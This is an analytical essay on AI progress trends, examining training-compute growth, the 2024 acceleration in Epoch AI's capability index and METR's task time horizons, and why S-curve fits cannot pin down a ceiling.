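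Epoch AI looked for further acceleration in the 2024 data. Adding a second kink worsened the BIC by 6.2, and the kink's date could fall almost anywhere from late 2013 to late 2023. A hyperbola worsened the BIC by only 2.7, so the data don't exclude a gentle acceleration. Epoch AI remarked that the difference between growth before and after 2010 might point to a smooth acceleration over the long run. The later data rule out much further steepening, but they can't show how abruptly growth sped up around 2010.

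The change easily passes a forecasting check. The line fitted to systems from 1952 to 2009 gives about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP when extended to early 2022. The line fitted to later systems gives 6 × 10²² for the same date, three million times as much. In 2024 Epoch AI ran a retrospective check that started from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP and applied fourfold yearly growth. This gave 1 × 10²⁵ for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out with an estimated 2 × 10²⁵, and 4 × 10²⁵ for that December, when Gemini Ultra came out with an estimated 5 × 10²⁵.

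OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time did much worse. Extrapolated from AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system at the top of the 2018 chart, it implies a training run of about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by May 2020. GPT-3, the largest model released by then, used less than 1/200 of that. The 2018 forecasters were right that growth had sped up, but they greatly overestimated the new rate.

Changing the vertical scale is less of a concern for compute than for capability scores, since compute has a meaningful unit. Independent measures give less support for a change around 2010. Sevilla and some of his co-authors had earlier found that parameter counts doubled every 18 to 24 months from 2000 to 2021 across application domains, with no bend around 2010. For language models, they found that growth sped up between 2016 and 2018. These findings don't contradict the compute series, since developers can train a model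 of the same size on more data, but they do mean the case for a change around 2010 depends mostly on compute and the historical record.

### Whether the choice of systems produced the bend

Nobody has a random sample of AI systems. OpenAI picked ones that had "used a lot of compute for their time". Sevilla and colleagues required at least one of the following: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance in performance, or notable use. They selected systems since 2020 subjectively.

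The rules for which models count as notable have changed since then. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reports that by April 2025 a model could qualify if its training cost more than one million dollars, and Epoch AI's documentation includes a similar rule. Selecting models by cost in effect selects them by compute. It adds expensive recent models and hardly any old ones, which makes the fitted line steeper and may account for some of the increase from 4.1 to 4.7. Sevilla and colleagues expected a bias in the other direction, because the largest models in their data had been growing more slowly than the rest.

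Selection can therefore change the slope, but it is unlikely to have created the bend. The largest system from 2010 in Epoch AI's table, a language model from Johns Hopkins University, used 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Less than ten years later, GPT-3 used nearly six million times as much. At the pace of Moore's law, compute would have grown about 28-fold over that period. For the slow trend to have continued unnoticed, someone would have had to train a system with about 10²² FLOP in 2010. On OpenAI's assumptions about chip use, that would have taken one of the graphics cards used to train AlexNet more than 600 years. A laboratory with hundreds of cards could have done it, but such a large project is very unlikely to have gone unrecorded.

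Selection could still distort the date. A few forgotten systems from 2005 to 2011 would strongly affect where the lines cross, because the dataset contains so few from those years.

### A large-scale era, or a few outliers

Sevilla and colleagues proposed a further era beginning with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015, when large companies had started to train models with about a hundred times the compute of the main trend. Training compute for these large-scale models doubled only about every 10 months, while compute for other models continued to double every 5 to 6 months.

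Sevilla and colleagues chose the large-scale models by looking at the chart, then found a numerical threshold that reproduced their choice. A model counted as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models of about the same date. In a normal distribution, 22% of values are that high. Of the 79 systems from 2016 to 2022, 19 (24%) met the threshold, so the group's size isn't evidence that it was separate from the rest. Lower thresholds barely changed the growth rates, but that doesn't show that there were two groups either. Sevilla and colleagues were not confident in the distinction.

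Sevilla and colleagues preferred two trends partly because a single one seemed to break down after 2017. Alex Lyzhov had pointed out that GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, released more than two years earlier. But trends fitted to short periods are unreliable when the data are this scattered. When Sevilla and colleagues fitted a single trend to all the models from AlexNet to December 2017, the doubling time was 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure. It was 4.5 months from then to early 2022, but 5.7 months over the whole period. Growth could be faster in both parts than over the whole because the two fitted lines didn't have to join. Together they imply that the compute of a typical system fell to a twentieth of its previous level in December 2017, which didn't happen.

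In 2024 Epoch AI found that two models, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, were enough to distort the frontier trend. Epoch AI's more recent table lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/200 of the amount implied by OpenAI's estimate of a 300,000-fold increase since AlexNet. The table doesn't explain the difference. It may reflect a different view of what counts as training, since most of the compute went into simulating games to generate data. On the new figures, compute rose about 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 5.8 months, which is close to the general trend. GPT-3 then used nearly 480 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, rather than 1.5 times as much.

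The first AlphaGo no longer stands out either, because it used only about a quarter more compute than a December 2014 language model now in the table. The evidence for a separate era starting in 2015 is now weak, although companies' budgets grew enormously after that year.

In 2024 Epoch AI redefined a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest when released. On the same data, this change raised the estimated growth in the largest models' training compute from 3.7-fold to 5.3-fold a year. With the two AlphaGo systems left out, the best fit had a bend in January 2018 (interval October 2016 to August 2019), after which compute grew 4.2-fold a year. Including the bend improved the BIC by about 21, so the better-supported bend in this period is a slowdown. Epoch AI suggested, with little confidence, that developers had been catching up with the hardware already available and then needed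 large dedicated clusters to go further.

A bend can come from a change in the kinds of models at the frontier, as the history of language models illustrates. Their training compute grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017 to May 2024, much faster than the field's. They started far below the largest systems in other areas and caught up in about 2020. After that, the growth rate for the largest language models slowed to about fivefold a year.

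### The compute trend in 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year.

The latest part of this trend is hard to check. Epoch AI's summary of its findings lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. At fivefold growth per year, the record in November 2026 should be about eight times larger. For Claude Opus 4, a closed model from 2025, Epoch AI has only an estimate marked "speculative", which means it could be off by a factor of up to 30 in either direction, equivalent to about two years of growth at the current rate.

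Developers may also be using their compute differently. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the big companies have put a great deal of it into experiments to find better training methods before committing to a large run. Total spending is still growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, but those totals also include the costs of experiments and of running models for customers. The public estimates might look much the same whether growth in the largest training runs has slowed since mid-2025 or developers have merely stopped publishing the details.

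## The 2024 acceleration in capability measures

Training compute grew at a fairly steady rate in the years around 2024, so if AI models began improving faster then, the cause was probably something other than faster compute growth. Several analyses find a speed-up in 2024. The dates they give for it differ by up to nine months, and their estimates of its size range from a 40% increase to more than a doubling.

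Epoch AI dated a kink in the ECI to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October. Ho and colleagues had used the same single-break method on the capability scores that became the ECI. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update with more tasks, gives a much shorter doubling time for models since 2024 than for the whole series. In a later analysis, with data to September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning models and to all others.

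| Analysis | Date of change | Slower rate | Faster rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ECI | 8 April 2024 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.85 |
| Ho and colleagues, capability scores | April 2024 | 0.352 units a year | 0.689 units a year | 1.95 |
| Epoch AI, time horizons | October 2024 | – | – | 1.4 |
| METR, time horizons | January 2024 (chosen) | doubling in 197 days | doubling in 89 days | 2.2 |
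| Epoch AI, ECI, two groups of models | September 2024 (chosen) | 6.4 points a year | 14.2 points a year | 2.2 |

The first two rows are nearly the same result. Judging by the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, one of Ho and colleagues' units equals about 24 ECI points, so their slopes convert to 8.4 and 16.4 points a year. Both analyses also use Epoch AI's collection of benchmark scores. The two periods in METR's row overlap because the 197-day figure covers every model since 2019, including those from the recent period of faster growth.

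### How strong the ECI kink is

Adding a bend in April to a single straight line cuts its squared error by 42%, more than the 28% needed to lower the BIC. Epoch AI resampled the frontier models 2,000 times, and the line with the bend had the lower BIC in about 80% of the samples. The 90% interval for the slope ratio is 1.3 to 3.1.

Neither check fully settles whether chance could have produced the bend. The change in slope is about 3.2 times its standard error if April is treated as chosen in advance. In the dispute over global warming, the threshold for significance after allowing for the search over dates was 3.11. It could well be higher for a series of only 17 points, so the bend is borderline by that standard.

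Epoch AI compared the joined lines only with a straight line, but a parabola can also be fitted to its published scores. For the same 17 models, the parabola has a BIC of about 48.5, compared with 47.0 for the joined lines and 50.4 for the straight line. The scores are therefore slightly better evidence for a kink than for a steady acceleration.

The earlier line also hides an uneven history, which appears when one follows the record-holders in Epoch AI's table.

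| Period | From | To | Points gained | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to March 2023 | GLaM (Google) | GPT-4 | 16.8 | 13 |
| March 2023 to February 2024 | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| February 2024 to November 2025 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 3 Pro | 27.4 | 16 |

The slow regime of 8 points a year averages a fast climb up to GPT-4 and a standstill after it, when no model clearly beat GPT-4 for a year. Scores from before 2023 are rough (GLaM's 90% interval runs from 89 to 116), so the early climb may have been slower or faster than the table suggests. But the size of the acceleration depends on whether the fit includes that climb. If the data start with GPT-4 and the break stays on 8 April, the earlier slope drops from 8 to about 3 points a year, and the speed-up grows from less than twofold to about sixfold. Epoch AI says that leaving out the older models doesn't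 substantially change its conclusions, which may be true of whether there was a break but isn't true of how large it was.

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how soon their method would detect an acceleration. They generated hundreds of simulated models whose capability rose at a steady pace until the start of 2027 and twice as fast afterwards. They gave each model scores on a random quarter of 30 simulated benchmarks, estimated the models' capabilities from those scores, and fitted two joined lines to the frontier. With a realistic amount of noise, the method detected the doubling within two to three months. Raising the noise from half that level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

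The method also raised many false alarms. In artificial data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would be only about 2.6 times as likely when there was an acceleration as when there was none. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag periods for closer study. It would not have raised an alarm on the historical scores, since the measured ratio of 1.95 fell just short of their threshold of 2.

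Every accelerating series in this test had exactly one break, as the fitted model assumes. The test therefore can't show how the method handles a jump, a gradual acceleration, or a lull like the one after GPT-4.

### Doubling times and the choice of tasks

In its update, METR increased its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

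| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks (days) | Doubling time, new tasks (days) |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 | 197 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The trend since 2023 became steeper because the new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%, although the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and considers them an improvement overall. But the update shows that a reasonable revision of the tasks can change the estimated pace by a quarter.

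METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, partly because those models would have needed different software to use its tools, so the long series joins their old horizons to the new ones. The new tasks lowered the original GPT-4's horizon from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, or about 0.6 of a doubling. If they would have lowered the earlier models' horizons too, the combined series understates growth up to GPT-4 and exaggerates the later bend.

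The lull also appears on the new tasks, where the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November 2023 version 3.6 minutes. A fit that begins in January 2024 starts at the end of this flat stretch.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had made the trend too steep. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the software that fit each model's success rate against task length had penalized steep curves, making all the curves slightly too shallow. This tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Removing the penalty cut recent horizons by up to 20%.

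A 20% cut in the time horizon is about a third of a doubling. If the error had grown steadily from nothing to 20% over the two years from January 2024, removing it would lengthen the doubling time from 89 days to about 92. Other changes to the analysis can have larger effects. Reasonable alternatives to METR's S-curve lower recent horizons by up to 35%, and leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to just over 7. METR estimates that accounting for errors in the human completion times would lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out anything from 0 to 60%. Even a 60% reduction, reached gradually over two years, would give a doubling time of only about 106 days, which is still nearly twice as fast as the long-run trend.

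The date of the change in the horizons is less certain than the change itself. One forum user removed a random fifth of the record-setting models from METR's data, refitted the joined lines, and repeated this thousands of times. The 5th percentile of the break dates was 2023.00, the median 2024.31 (late April) and the 95th percentile 2024.36 (mid-May). The distribution has a long tail of early dates and almost no late ones. Its spread is too narrow to serve as a confidence interval, because each trial keeps 80% of the models. Standard theory for this kind of resampling would roughly double the spread.

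Epoch AI places the break in time horizons in October, about five months after the latest date in that range. The two analyses covered different periods and used different selections of the models METR evaluated, which was enough to move the estimated break from before the release of the first reasoning model to after it.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues that the horizons are too noisy to interpret over short periods. It says the intervals for GPT-4, from March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, overlap substantially although the newer model was obviously better. On METR's original tasks, the intervals barely overlap, at 2.5 to 9.7 minutes for GPT-4 and 9.5 to 34 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also include the uncertainty from drawing an entirely new set of tasks. Because both models attempted largely the same tasks, a direct comparison is more precise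 than the intervals suggest. Still, too few record-setting models came out between these two to show in which month the trend changed.

### Eight curves tested on later models

In a broader study published in April 2026, Epoch AI judged curves by how well they predicted the results of models not used to fit them. The study used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

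Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure:

- a single straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
- joined lines with at most one break, which the BIC could reject in favour of a single line
- five smoothly accelerating curves: a straight line with a logarithmic term, a parabola, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola

For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted every curve to models released up to June 2024, predicted the scores of later models, and recorded the errors. It then added one model to the fitted data and repeated the process until the data ran out. The main criterion for ranking the curves, chosen in advance, was the typical error on models released within six months after the last one in the fit. To see how far the ranking depended on individual models, Epoch AI left out each model in turn and noted which other curves then came first.

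More frequent releases can make progress look faster, so Epoch AI also ran its analysis on several versions of the data. One version used only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another estimated a value for every day by interpolating between records. The main conclusions were the same for each version.

On three of the four measures, progress clearly sped up relative to a straight line fitted to data from 2023 onward. The separate lines for reasoning and other models gave the best predictions across these three. Reasoning models started from a higher level, and their scores then rose two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, so Epoch AI doesn't claim to know the precise growth rate. On the WeirdML index, a single straight line predicted best.

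This is better evidence than the April kink because the comparison included smooth curves, and a curve that only followed scatter in the old data would have tended to predict badly. The separate lines also predicted better than joined lines, which suggests that the change included a jump, since joined lines can't represent one.

The forecast comparison gives the separate lines an advantage because Epoch AI estimated their slopes without using later data but chose how to divide the models after seeing which ones had pulled away. Someone forecasting in mid-2024 wouldn't have known that reasoning models were about to become a separate category. The comparison therefore supports the separate lines more as a description of what happened than as a method anyone could have used at the time.

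### Why the fitted break comes before o1-preview

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. The 90% interval for the ECI break runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, ending more than three weeks before that release. This would rule out the models as the cause if the trend changed slope without a jump, as the interval assumes. If scores also jumped upward, the lines fitted before and after the break would cross earlier than the true break date, by the size of the jump divided by the change in slope.

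Epoch AI doesn't calculate how early, but its later table has the numbers needed to do so. The index rises by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models, a difference of 8. In September 2024, o1-preview scored 135.8 and o1-mini 136.6, while the best non-reasoning model, a new version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 132.7. With a jump of 3 to 4 points, the two trend lines cross four and a half to six months before o1-preview, between mid-March and late April 2024, even though the calculation doesn't assume that anything happened that spring.

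The crossing date agrees with 8 April partly by luck. Measuring the jump between the two fitted lines instead of between individual models gives 4.7 points and moves the crossing to early February. The line for non-reasoning models also depends heavily on GPT-4, the only one of its ten models from 2023. Without GPT-4, the line's slope rises from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year, and the crossing moves back by most of a year, to the spring of 2023.

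A least-squares fit of joined lines also doesn't have to put its break at the crossing. With evenly spaced models and 14 months of data after a jump of this size, the fit would put the break in June, about three months too early. June is still about two months from the published date.

The date of one model accounts for about half of that gap. Epoch AI's original analysis lists Gemini 1.5 Pro once, dated 24 May 2024, with a score of 132.3. The later table lists two versions: one from May that scored 127.2, below the record at the time, and one from September that scored 132.7. The original analysis therefore seems to have paired the September version's score with the May version's date. If so, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June, would replace Gemini 1.5 Pro on the frontier. Refitting the 17 scores with this change moves the best break about five weeks later, to mid-May.

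One can also compare the two explanations directly on those scores. Fitting two separate lines, split at o1-preview's release date, takes four parameters, the same number as fitting two connected lines and estimating the date where they meet.

| Data | Squared error, joined lines with the best break date | Squared error, separate lines changing on 12 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 138 | 133 |
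| With Gemini 1.5 Pro redated | 141 | 128 |

The separate lines fit slightly better in both cases. In the second, they show a jump of 5.6 points and an increase in slope from 7.9 to 13.5 points a year. The difference in fit is too small to establish that the change came in September, and it is little evidence of what caused the change. But it means that the April date is no real evidence against reasoning models as the cause.

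Some evidence suggests that progress had sped up before o1-preview. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-4.5 a year later, the best non-reasoning models gained 10.8 points a year, about three quarters of the pace of reasoning models. If reasoning training alone explained the acceleration, non-reasoning models should have stayed on the old trend.

How much non-reasoning models sped up depends on which earlier trend is used as the baseline. They sped up dramatically compared with the standstill of 2023, a little compared with the average of 8 points a year since late 2021, and not at all compared with the climb that ended with GPT-4. Other developers could have produced the same recovery by catching up with GPT-4 and then passing it, without any new method.

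A new training method could also explain the acceleration. Companies may have used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers before they released models that reason at length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the usual example because it was unusually good at software engineering for a non-reasoning model. On METR's original tasks it had a time horizon of 19 minutes, about twice that of any earlier model in Epoch AI's copy of the data, but on the ECI it was only about a point above GPT-4o. Such training should produce a gain concentrated in programming, but better programming data could too.

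The distinction between reasoning and non-reasoning models is imprecise. Epoch AI notes that three things changed within a few months: companies used more computing power to answer each question, they relied more on reinforcement learning after the initial training, and models began to write out intermediate steps. For simplicity, its later analysis counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. The scores can't be used to separate the effects of these changes. Most likely, a recovery began in early 2024, and reasoning models then caused a jump late that year and faster growth afterwards, so a single break date can't describe both the recovery and the effect of reasoning models.

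### How general the acceleration was

The three measures overlap, so their speeding up together is weaker evidence of a real change than it would be if they were independent. The mathematics index draws on MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and a mock version of the AIME, a competition for school students. Ho and colleagues also used all three of these benchmarks to estimate general capability. The measures cover many of the same models too, so one unusually strong release can raise all of them.

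The measures also cover similar kinds of work. Epoch AI points out that the acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, which AI companies have targeted. Computers can check answers in both fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Progress in work that is harder to grade, such as writing or giving advice, may not have sped up as much.

The acceleration would still be real in that case, since a model that writes much better programs is more useful whatever its developer was aiming for. But a rise in an index of general capability would be a misleading guide to other kinds of work. The problem would be worse if companies had trained for particular tests, because scores could rise without a matching gain in ability even within programming and mathematics.

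Ho and colleagues looked for signs of such training. They divided recent benchmarks into those with a score published by a major AI company and those without, and estimated each model's capability separately from each group. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that companies reported, or about two months of progress at the post-2024 rate. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences as large (the p-values averaged 0.22). This result makes it less likely that companies had greatly inflated their scores on favoured benchmarks. But the test compares levels of capability, not rates of improvement, and training aimed at mathematics in general would raise scores on both reported and unreported mathematics tests.

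The newest benchmarks may also distort the trend. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these are, because few models have done well on them yet. Models that do well on them would then get too much credit, which would steepen the latest part of the trend. But the slope hardly depended on which benchmarks they used. When they dropped random groups of benchmarks 100 times, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 using all of them. However, random removal wouldn't reveal an error that all the new benchmarks share.

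WeirdML is the one measure that didn't speed up, and it is a programming test, so the acceleration can't have been uniform even within programming. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. If so, part of the gain on the other measures may come from models learning to use tools and correct their own mistakes over many steps. These skills help on METR's tasks, but models have little opportunity to use them on WeirdML.

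The result could also reflect a lack of data. The WeirdML index covers only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, which is too short a period for a reliable estimate of the old slope. To lengthen that period, analysts would have to test more models from 2023 and early 2024, but METR has found that companies have withdrawn some of the older ones.

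## The S-curve fitted to task horizons and its inflection point of June 2025

In early 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that progress might soon level off. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons and found that its inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. METR's next results were far above the curve. Even if the forecast had been right, the data could not have supported a date for the inflection point or a ceiling for the curve.

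### A close fit in minutes

Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the task horizons of the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They estimated the curve's three parameters (a ceiling, a growth rate and an inflection date) by least squares on the horizons in untransformed minutes. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, so the typical error was about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 for the exponential.

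Ge and colleagues concede that this comparison isn't fair. They fitted the S-curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR fitted its line to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so measuring the errors in minutes favours the S-curve. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and they tested both fits on the data they had used to fit the S-curve.

When errors are measured in minutes, the newest models account for most of the sum of squared errors. The exponential's 15 squared errors add up to about 5,100. Missing GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes by 50 minutes would contribute 2,500 of that, while giving GPT-2 a horizon of 20 seconds, ten times too long, would contribute less than 0.1.

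The paper doesn't give the fitted ceiling, but one can estimate it from the inflection date and two of METR's horizons. OpenAI's o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes, came out 183 days before the inflection, and GPT-5 came out 62 days after it. A logistic curve through both points has a ceiling of about 220 minutes. If the paper's curve passed ten minutes below or above GPT-5's horizon, the ceiling would be roughly 205 or 230 minutes, so three and a half hours is a reasonable estimate.

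Extended backwards, the estimated curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 15 seconds, but METR measured more than 5 minutes. It gives GPT-2 less than a thousandth of a second instead of two seconds. These errors are very large on a logarithmic scale but add little to a total error measured in minutes. Each curve does well on the measure its makers chose, so we can't tell from the errors of 27 and 340 which shape is right.

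Ge and colleagues present their date as a correction to METR, which they say fitted S-curves and found inflection points far in the future. They cite Appendix D.1 of Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the time horizon. In the version that includes OpenAI's o3, the passage on S-curves is in Appendix H.1 and gives no inflection date. Kwa and colleagues write there that the early part of a logistic curve looks very similar to an exponential, and that without signs of levelling off it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". They kept the exponential because two parameters already gave an R² of at least 0.96, and they expected a more flexible curve to overfit their 12 frontier models.

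The two teams therefore disagree less than a reader might assume from the headline dates. Ge and colleagues also write that the data alone aren't enough to rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau.

### Multiplying S-curves

Their second model is an attempt to supply a reason for a plateau. On this account, the basic abilities of language models grew exponentially until the cost of scaling held them back, and training models to reason then took over as the source of growth. They write the horizon as

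h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r),

where *b* is base capability, *r* is reasoning capability, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Both *b* and *r* follow logistic curves in the release date, and *r* counts only for models trained to reason. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning, which was four months in the future when the paper appeared.

They multiply the components because reasoning is of little use without a strong base model. Multiplication also helps to explain why growth can look exponential for so long. The theorem in the paper covers a simplified case, a product of *k* logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points:

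f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), with α at least 2,

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Before the first inflection, the product grows roughly like e^(kx). After the last one it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself. In between it roughly follows

exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²),

which still rises steeply until the last component levels off.

The growth rate of a product is the sum of its components' growth rates. Each of the *k* components contributes about 1 well before its inflection and about 0 well after it, so the total falls from *k* to zero in stages. The table shows three components that inflect at times 4, 8 and 12.

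| Time | Components at or past their inflection | Total, share of ceiling | Gain per unit of time, share of ceiling | Growth rate, share of its initial value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.0003% | 0.0007% | 83% |
| 8 | 2 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 50% |
| 12 | 3 | 49% | 25% | 17% |
| 16 | 3 | 98% | 1.8% | 0.6% |

On a linear axis, the total keeps getting steeper until about time 12, even though two of its components have passed their inflection points by time 8. A steepening chart is therefore no evidence that every source of progress is still accelerating. Base capability could have begun to level off in November 2024 without causing an inflection in the horizons.

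The theorem is less helpful for explaining METR's data. On a logarithmic axis, growth in the theorem's product slows throughout, whereas growth in METR's horizons sped up in 2024. The fitted model can reproduce a speed-up because its second factor, 1 + γ₂r, stays close to 1 until reasoning arrives and only then adds growth. Both the theorem and the fitted model assume the final plateau, since every component has a ceiling and no new components appear. Ge and colleagues say that progress in their model levels off unless there are significant breakthroughs.

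Ge and colleagues also take the second model's fit as a sign that logistic components are more plausible than exponential ones. The mean squared error was 204 with logistic components, 512 with flexible splines and 2,875 with exponentials. But when γ₂ is close to zero, the exponential version turns into a single exponential like METR's, which had an error of 340, so it could have done at least about that well. The ranking is weak evidence about the shape of growth, because Ge and colleagues chose the exponential version's parameters to predict which tasks each AI model would complete, and only afterwards measured the error in minutes.

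In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) added S-curves instead of multiplying them. They fitted a sum of logistic curves to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023, and checked the result against counts of AI papers. They estimated that the current wave grew fastest around 2024, and they expect deep learning to decline around 2035–2040 if no fundamental innovation replaces it. In a sum, unlike in the product above, an early wave can level off visibly before the next one starts, which suits a field with a history of booms and lulls. But counts of systems and papers measure activity, and a field can publish less while its best models improve faster. The estimated peak in growth also comes only about a year after the data end.

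### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

S-curve forecasts often put the inflection point close to the present. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) simulated an epidemic and fitted a logistic curve to the case count at successive dates. The estimated inflection point kept moving forward with the forecast date until the real one arrived. They found the same pattern in predictions of peak oil, which forecasters have repeatedly declared imminent while world production kept rising. A peer-reviewed forecast from July 2020 predicted that COVID-19 infections worldwide would total 14.12 million, but when Sandberg and colleagues wrote a year later, the count was at least ten times as high.

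The algebra of the logistic curve explains why. Far below the ceiling *L*, the curve is almost exactly

y = L e^(−kt₀) × e^(kt).

Early data can determine the growth rate *k* and the product L e^(−kt₀), but they can't separate the ceiling *L* from the inflection date t₀. The same data still fit if *L* doubles and t₀ moves later by one doubling time, (ln 2)/k, because e^(−kt₀) then halves and the product stays the same.

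Suppose a horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months. The table gives the horizon in hours for three ceilings and for an exponential with no ceiling.

| Ceiling (hours) | Inflection (month) | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 24 | 7.1 | 32 | 57 |
| 128 | 28 | 7.5 | 43 | 102 |
| 1,024 | 40 | 7.9 | 60 | 341 |
| None | None | 8.0 | 64 | 512 |

After a year of data, the four curves are within about 12% of one another, a difference far too small for METR to measure. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, runs from 5 to 66 hours. By month 36, the highest forecast is nine times the lowest.

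By the same rule, a ceiling a thousand times higher delays the inflection by only about ten doublings, or 40 months at this pace. So someone who is sure that growth must slow within a decade may still have almost no idea how capable AI systems will be when it does.

Sandberg and colleagues show that even perfect data may not reveal the ceiling. If growth is exactly exponential up to half the ceiling and slows only after that, measurements from the earlier period contain no information about the ceiling. A logistic fit still returns one because its formula ties the first slight slowing to the eventual limit, but the early data can't establish whether real growth follows that formula.

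Once growth has clearly passed the inflection, the data determine the ceiling better than they do the growth rate. Ge and colleagues believed growth had reached that stage, but only three of their 15 models came out after 6 June 2025: Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection, so an inflection fitted near the end of a series puts the ceiling at roughly twice the latest values. Their estimated ceiling was 1.6 times GPT-5's horizon.

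The forum post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes to the data, including a straight line, an accelerating curve and an S-curve with a ceiling on ability. The forecasts depended heavily on the shape, but the data hardly favoured one over another, so a forecaster's choice among them depends on prior beliefs.

### What METR measured next

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, at the same time as the preprint. The fitted S-curve gives a horizon of a little over three hours for that date, but METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, more than three times the curve's ceiling. METR then estimated "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, which was the last point on the plot in May 2026, according to Nguyen and Fithian.

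The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) declared the S-curve debunked "in real time" because OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the day the preprint appeared. A release alone doesn't show how long a model's task horizon is, and METR's newer measurements aren't directly comparable with its older ones. METR had by then moved to its larger set of tasks, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Dividing the 12-hour horizon by 1.55 to adjust for this gives nearly eight hours, still twice the S-curve's ceiling. With the same adjustment, only the low end of METR's interval falls below three and a half hours.

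Comparing growth instead of levels avoids most of this difficulty. Between the releases of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the S-curve rises by about 40%, while the horizon measured on the new tasks more than tripled.

METR's January update, published before the preprint, already contained evidence against the ceiling. It included Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in the same month as the last model in the fit and had a horizon of nearly five hours on the new tasks and more than four on the original ones. GPT-5 had a horizon of about three and a half hours on the new tasks, which matches the curve's ceiling. The apparent levelling-off in 2025 was therefore partly due to the old tasks, few of which take people eight hours or longer.

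The exponential trend, which doubles every seven months, missed the horizon METR measured by slightly more than the S-curve did. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for reaching a horizon of one working month (167 hours) was mid-2029, and running their trend back from there gives about two and a half hours for February 2026. They had also extrapolated the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, which gave about even odds of a one-month horizon by the end of 2027. They had little confidence in that trend because it rested on seven models, but Claude Opus 4.6 was much closer to it.

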